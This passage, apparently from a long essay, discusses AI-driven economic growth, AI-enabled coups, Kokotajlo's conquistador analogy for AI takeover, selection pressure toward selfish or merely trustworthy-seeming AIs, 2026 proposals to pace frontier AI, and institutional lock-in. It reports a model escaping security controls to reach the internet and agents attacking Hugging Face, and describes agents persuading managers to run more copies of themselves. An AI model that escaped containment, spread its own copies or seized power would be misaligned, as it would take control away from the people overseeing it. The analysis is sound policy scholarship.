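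The eightfold figure is on the high side. By Angus Maddison's estimates, Britain produced about 1% of world output in 1500, 3% in 1700 and 9% in 1870, so the rise reaches eightfold only if it includes the two centuries before 1700, which predate the factories. From 1700 to 1870 the rise was about threefold. A similar rise would take the United States to roughly half of world output, which is Davidson's threshold.

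Britain also tried and failed to keep its technology to itself. It banned skilled textile workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater left anyway in 1789, having memorised the details of the spinning machines, and within a few years he was running a mill in Rhode Island.

Davidson considers copying the most serious objection. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so competing American AI companies would earn the most by helping factories in other countries, such as Germany, make robots, which would then be in those countries. To stop this, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies badly want to make. Davidson thinks blocking them would take a large, coordinated effort, perhaps by an alliance that already restricts chip exports to its rivals.

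Members of such an alliance would also have reason to worry about each other, because if 51 of 100 equal actors can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold an alliance together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

A lead in output need not be enormous to matter militarily. The notes to Forethought's conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggest that a country with twice its rival's output might have the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology, since output has taken about 30 years to double. That comparison is too simple if the extra output comes from building more of the same factories, which would produce more of today's weapons rather than better ones. The conversation also raises the possibility that an authoritarian state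 could lose the race to build advanced AI and still win the industrial one.

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose it has $1 trillion of equipment, everyone else has $400 trillion, and its AI is nine months ahead of any rival's. To overtake everyone else in that time, it would have to double its equipment every month, reaching $512 trillion. At one doubling a year, it would have only $1.7 trillion. Davidson considers it plausible but unlikely that a company would outgrow the world, since the government would also have to refrain from intervening.

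### Seizing power with AI

A small group might not need to outgrow its rivals if it could take over a government that was already powerful. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) think the people most likely to try this are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects. The paper focuses on AI that is better than top human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Such AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal to cooperate can stop a coup today.

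Davidson and colleagues identify three conditions that would make a coup easier. An institution's AI workforce might be loyal to its leader personally rather than to the law. Someone might secretly train AI systems to serve them, which would be hard to detect. Or a few people might have exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

Exclusive access depends most directly on how fast capability grows. If a company's internal systems are six months ahead of everyone else's and capability doubles yearly, a group inside the company has little that outsiders lack. If capability doubles monthly, the group has 64 times as much of it as outsiders, and a court or legislature could hardly respond within the six months. Chan and colleagues add that rivals might attack first if they expected a modest military lead to become decisive.

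The argument is fairly convincing about what a heavily automated state would make possible, but it doesn't show that such a state is close. People still command armies, fly most aircraft and staff the courts. A group attempting a coup would also have to trust its AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the group could not easily have people check the systems seizing power for it, so a human coup could make it much easier for the AI to take power for itself.

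### Cortés and Pizarro

Kokotajlo uses the Spanish conquests to argue that an AI would not need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, a history textbook. Two years later he held the Aztec capital. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro's few hundred men captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa while an army of about 40,000 was nearby. Kokotajlo thinks steel, horses and guns gave the Spanish a useful but limited advantage, and that they also won through experience, planning and skilful diplomacy.

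Critics replied that disease was the main cause of the Spanish conquests. Smallpox killed thousands in the Aztec capital in 1521, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives it as much weight as Spanish arms and strategy. Kokotajlo answered that even if the defenders had lost 90% of their strength, they would still have far outnumbered the Spanish. But an empire that loses most of its people may also lose its chain of command, and with it nearly all its ability to fight. Kokotajlo also pointed to Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured key trading ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the early 1500s without any help from disease. However, Albuquerque did not conquer the great states inland.

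The small number of Spaniards is also misleading, because Cortés had many thousands of local allies who wanted to be rid of the Aztecs, and Pizarro arrived after an Inca civil war. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists such divisions among the causes historians emphasise, along with boldness, firepower and horses. Other expeditions failed completely. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men in 1528, and only four are known to have survived.

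These cases show that an actor can take power without first producing most of the world's output. Kokotajlo suggests that the first conflict might be between people with AI advisers and people without them, and that the advisers might end up in charge of the winning side. The conquests also suggest that centralised states are easier to take over. Pizarro could issue orders through a captured emperor, while Florida had no central ruler who could be used this way. A government that ran on one AI system might be similarly vulnerable.

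### What selection would favour

If nobody gained a decisive lead, competition could still produce AI systems that nobody wanted. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) begins its argument with competition among companies and armed forces.

Companies copy the systems that earn them the most and drop the rest, so traits that help a system spread become more common whether or not anyone chose them. Hendrycks (2024) concludes in lecture slides that influential AI systems will tend to be selfish and that this will erode human control.

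Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on an economics blog, criticised Hendrycks for offering such extreme conclusions without a formal model. A very simple model shows what the argument has to assume. Suppose 1% of the AI agents in a market have a habit of persuading managers to run more copies of them, and this multiplies their ratio to the other agents by 1.2 every month. The ratio starts at 1 to 99, so they make up half the market after about 25 months (ln 99 / ln 1.2).

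Now suppose inspectors find and remove some of these agents.

| Share removed each month | Monthly change in the ratio | Time until half the market has the habit |
|---|---|---|
| None | ×1.2 | About 2 years |
| 10% | ×1.08 | About 5 years |
| 20% | ×0.96 | Never |

Selection for influence is therefore real, but it can be stopped. The result depends on how large the advantage is and how reliably people can recognise the habit.

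Boudry and Friederich (2024) make a more general version of this reply, arguing that evolution can be more or less Darwinian and that Hendrycks's argument is not compelling as it stands. Wolves had to compete for food and mates, but people decided which dogs would breed and mostly chose friendly ones. AI developers have even more control than dog breeders because they can change a system directly. Laws can also keep a dangerous product off the market, and buyers can refuse one that ignores instructions.

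People can select only for what they notice. Rye probably became a crop after growing as a weed in wheat fields. Farmers pulled out the plants that looked least like wheat, and over many generations the survivors came to resemble it. Buyers who reject AI systems that seem untrustworthy could likewise end up with systems that are good at seeming trustworthy. Buyers also care about price, and a company under pressure from cheaper rivals may accept a system it trusts less.

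### Wages in *The Age of Em*

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson works out the economic consequences of competition among many owners. He imagines that people learn to scan particular human brains and run them on computers before they can build other human-level AI. Each of these emulations, or "ems", can do the job of the person it was scanned from, and anyone with a computer and permission can copy it.

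Suppose an em costs $1 an hour to run and can earn $40 an hour. Its owner can profit by running a second copy, and so can every other owner. If wages halve every time the number of workers quadruples, they will reach $1 after the workforce has grown about 1,600-fold. After that, nobody gains from adding more copies. This is Malthus's mechanism, with computer hardware in place of food and copying in place of childbirth. In Hanson's scenario the economy doubles every month or so, so this growth, which is ten or eleven doublings of the workforce, could take less than a year.

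A person competing for the same job would also be offered about $1 an hour, too little to buy food. Hanson expects people to live on investments instead, because the em economy would make anyone who owns part of it very rich. People without property would depend on charity or the state.

AI companies in 2026 are building trained models rather than scanned brains, so many of the book's details about em life no longer seem useful as forecasts. The wage argument doesn't depend on those details, because it needs only workers that are cheap to copy and owners who compete. Competition is already cutting the price of AI services in China. The Business Times reports that the country has more than 1,100 language models and an intense price war, and that the industry could stay unprofitable until 2030.

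Governments could keep wages higher by limiting how many copies of an AI anyone may run or by taxing each copy. But a country that did this alone would lose work to countries that did not. A single dominant power could enforce either rule everywhere, but people would then have to trust whoever controlled it. To avoid both outcomes, rival countries would have to agree on common rules and find ways to check that the others were following them.

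## Whether people could slow the change and fix its direction

Agreeing on common rules takes years even among allies. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, apply from December 2027, 80 months later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, the slower of the rates in METR's data, it grows about 2,800-fold in 80 months.

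The comparison is slightly unfair to the EU. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, while they were debating the bill, and those rules took effect in August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Governments can also act within weeks in an emergency, as many did when Covid-19 spread in 2020, but they have to rely largely on powers and plans they already have.

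### What companies and governments did in 2026

In 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter asking governments to "pace" frontier AI, which means limiting how quickly the most capable systems improve. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for doing so in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. The second was that he thought agents like those that attacked Hugging Face in July could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable.

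He proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Governments would help them do this, because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Of these steps, Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access.

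The same month, OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models after one of them got past security controls and reached the internet without permission, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January. The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable.

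Governments mostly made voluntary arrangements. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The United States and China also agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents and to keep talking.

| Measure | What it commits anyone to do | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nothing | – |
| Amodei's three steps | Anthropic admits outside evaluators | Nobody, though the evaluators can report what they find |
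| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI stops some training until it decides to resume | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | Anthropic trains its next model later and delays using new models for some research | Anthropic |
| White House accord | Six companies monitor their models, check their own controls, hire an outside evaluator and set up a board committee | Nobody |
| US–China hotline and talks | The two governments share news of incidents and continue to meet | Nobody |

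None of these measures gives an outsider the power to stop a company from training a model. The accord is not a law, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor or testing method. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a new government task force will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

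Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company has kept its word. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post about Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original training date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security work is good enough to continue. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. The blogger still believes the company moved the date, because its share-sale prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Evaluators inside the company could confirm such dates more directly.

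Companies face the same difficulty with one another when they slow down. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that they make important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards. They say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". A company that can't see what its rivals are doing has a good reason to keep its own pauses short.

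### How much time the measures would buy

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much certain measures would delay AI progress. In the model, postponing one training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if research continues in the meantime, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If companies instead waited 14 days after every new AI model throughout takeoff, fully automated AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

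Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Lifland estimates that this would delay automated research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of wide ranges, and they assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The AI Futures Project's model had recently failed to predict how much AI would speed up research at Anthropic, so the figures are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

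A waiting period has more effect the faster AI improves. Suppose each generation of AI is twice as efficient as the last.

| Time to develop each generation | Yearly improvement without a wait | Yearly improvement with a three-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 2.5× | 2× |
| 3 months | 16× | 4× |
| 1 month | 4,096× | 8× |

The actual slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. But a minimum time between generations would stop rounds of improvement from getting ever shorter. Companies would have some incentive to call a large improvement a small one, so a regulator would need a reliable way to distinguish large improvements from small ones.

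### Stronger proposals

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare now for limits they might need later, because once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). They suggest placing auditors inside the leading companies, limiting how fast capabilities advance, and monitoring the riskiest AI experiments so that someone can shut them down. They also want companies to do AI research on computers with no outside connections. Governments would develop ways to verify an international agreement before negotiating one, and would plan for emergencies such as a major cyberattack or mass unemployment.

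Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed tying progress to safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out principles for a law that would let regulators block training or deployment when a model became much more capable without becoming correspondingly safer. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gives no specific thresholds. OpenAI suggests basing thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and first requiring companies to show that people can still monitor their models. It also wants limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence. Perplexity would need to be combined with other measures, as OpenAI accepts, because two models with the same perplexity could pose very different risks if only one could use the internet.

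Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are more cautious about slowing AI. They aren't sure it would do more good than harm, partly because governments might regulate badly. They want governments to decide in advance what level of automated research is too dangerous. If companies exceeded that level, governments would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Little would be lost if the danger never materialised. The plan depends on officials noticing in time that a company has exceeded the threshold, which is why Fist and colleagues also want companies to disclose more.

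The most ambitious proposal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project described in its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, about a year before companies would have fully automated AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

The agreement bans rapid, AI-driven acceleration and makes research at the largest training centres public, so each country can see what the others are doing. Companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, leaving nobody with a large secret advantage. If the agreement breaks down, each side can destroy the computing power the other has built since signing, for example with remote switches, so neither would gain much by leaving.

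The switches would probably be more credible in the early years than later. By 2038 the same computers might run hospitals and power grids, so a government might hesitate to destroy them. Inspectors would also have to find secret data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a draft treaty with a similar purpose, acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead in AI, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would bear costs. It argues that a race would be more dangerous.

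Amodei says that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate with China. If negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead. They disagree partly about China's likely response, which nobody has yet tested with a serious offer.

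### What a few extra years are worth

Noah Smith thinks most of this debate misses the point, because if AI can start an intelligence explosion once it reaches some level of ability, slower progress would only delay the explosion. Halving the pace might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and Smith doesn't believe people could organise one. The novelist Vernor Vinge gave the classic reason in 1993. He argued that automation brings such a large competitive advantage that banning it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

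Smith's arithmetic is right. If the threshold is *T* years away and progress slows to a fraction *f* of its former pace, then

delay = T × (1/f − 1)

Halving the pace of change five years before the threshold would delay the threshold by five years, but waiting until six months before would reduce the delay to six months. Anyone who intends to slow the change therefore has a reason to start early.

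His examples concern only when an explosion starts, but governments could also slow the explosion itself. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, AI progress reaches ten times its starting pace about 17 months after full automation. At half the speed, this would take about 34 months, so a law that took two years to pass would come in time instead of too late.

Smith also argues that safety research could not keep up with an explosion, and that superintelligent AI would set its own goals. This is a strong objection to leaving the hard problems until the explosion has begun, but a weaker one to using the years beforehand to learn how to give AI systems reliable goals, or to not fully automating research until someone knows how to do that. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too simple for researchers to learn much about the dangers from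 them. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects the work to take much longer. Neither estimate rests on experience, since nobody has yet aligned a superintelligent system.

People could also use the time to settle questions that are not technical, such as whether to hand authority to superintelligent systems. Lotz reports that some Anthropic employees expect people to do this safely instead of fighting to keep control. Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI, and has disputed Axios's account of the debate inside his company. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. At present a few companies could decide the question largely by themselves, but a delay of several years would give voters and legislatures a chance to decide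 it. That chance would matter less if the rules they chose did not last.

### Why early choices might last

Human institutions rarely keep their original rules for long. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton estimated that national constitutions written since 1789 had a life expectancy of about 19 years. The few institutions that have lasted much longer have usually changed. The Catholic Church, which is nearly 2,000 years old, condemned lending at interest in the Middle Ages and now allows it.

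China's civil service examinations came closer to keeping the same content. From the early 1300s, candidates had to follow one scholar's interpretation of Confucius, and this remained the standard for nearly 600 years, through two changes of dynasty. The government abolished the examinations in 1905, after military defeats had convinced many officials that China needed Western science and technology.

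In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence could remove most of the usual causes of such change.

| Why institutions change | How AI could prevent it |
|---|---|
| Leaders die and their successors want something else | Exact copies of the same system stay in charge |
| People reinterpret the founding rules | A preserved system that understood the founders can explain what they meant |
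| Officials and soldiers disobey | AI systems with the institution's goals do their jobs |
| Accidents or decay damage the records | Many copies in different places allow errors to be found and corrected |
| Rivals conquer the institution or outcompete it | It can't, unless the institution is already stronger than all of them |

Digital copying makes goals much easier to preserve than it sounds. Suppose an institution stores three copies of its goals, each with an independent 1% chance of being damaged in any year, and once a year restores any damaged copy to match the majority. The goals are lost only if at least two copies are damaged in the same year, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

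| Copies | Average time until most copies fail in the same year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years |
| 3 | 3,400 years |
| 5 | 100,000 years |
| 7 | 3 million years |
| 11 | 2 billion years |

An accurate record doesn't ensure that anyone will follow it, so Finnveden and colleagues' argument also requires AI systems that reliably pursue the goals they are given, and an institution powerful enough to defend itself. They think that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create such an institution, it could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They argue only that this would be technically possible, not that it will happen.

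Such permanence could preserve mistakes as well as good rules. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1896 that the constitutional promise of equal protection allowed racial segregation, then ruled in 1954 that the same promise forbade segregation in state schools. An AI system that had preserved the 1896 interpretation would have prevented this correction.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill argues more broadly that several events this century could have effects that don't fade over time, even if they don't cause human extinction. These events include the creation of institutions enforced by AI, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the appearance of people or digital minds that never have to die.

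Early events can strongly influence an outcome without fully determining it. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that could be anywhere between 0% and 100%. If the first ball is red, the expected final share rises from 50% to 67%. Once the urn holds 50 of each colour, another red draw raises the expected final share only from 50% to 50.5%.

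Early rules for AI could work in a similar way. If the first laws let AI systems own companies, for example, those companies could spend money defending the laws, and other businesses would come to depend on them. The comparison fails if a later war or revolution can destroy both the laws and the support they have built up, as has happened to most constitutions. MacAskill's argument also depends on whether AI would make such upheavals rarer.

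### Why they might not

An institution that never learned would become less competent as the world changed. A copy of a tax system from 2030 would be of little use in 2130 if companies had started trading in things nobody had imagined in 2030. But a system that keeps learning may come to interpret its goals differently. Its founders could let some copies learn and have unchanged originals check their decisions. But the originals would then have to judge work that depends on a century of knowledge they lack, like tax inspectors who no longer understand the rules.

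Copies can also all go wrong in the same way. The calculation above holds only if copies fail independently, but a flaw in the original would be in every copy, and comparing them would not reveal it. Some flaws appear only when copies interact, as the bias in Ashery and colleagues' naming experiment did. If developers can't predict how 24 agents will choose a name, it is too early to assume they could keep the behaviour of millions unchanged for centuries.

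Competition would also cause change. If several countries kept their own AI systems and armies, each would have to adopt whatever made its rivals stronger, as China eventually did when it gave up the old examinations. That would make a single permanent set of rules unlikely, though it wouldn't protect people from the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The powers that could prevent this kind of competition could also become permanent. To enforce a worldwide slowdown, governments would need to inspect data centres, control chips and punish anyone who cheated. Fist and colleagues warn against creating a regulatory system that a small group of companies could misuse to gain power, and governments could misuse one in the same way. One safeguard would be to make the rules expire unless legislatures renewed them, as some emergency laws already do. For automated enforcement,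 that would work only if the machines stopped when the rules expired and enough people still knew how to do the work without them.
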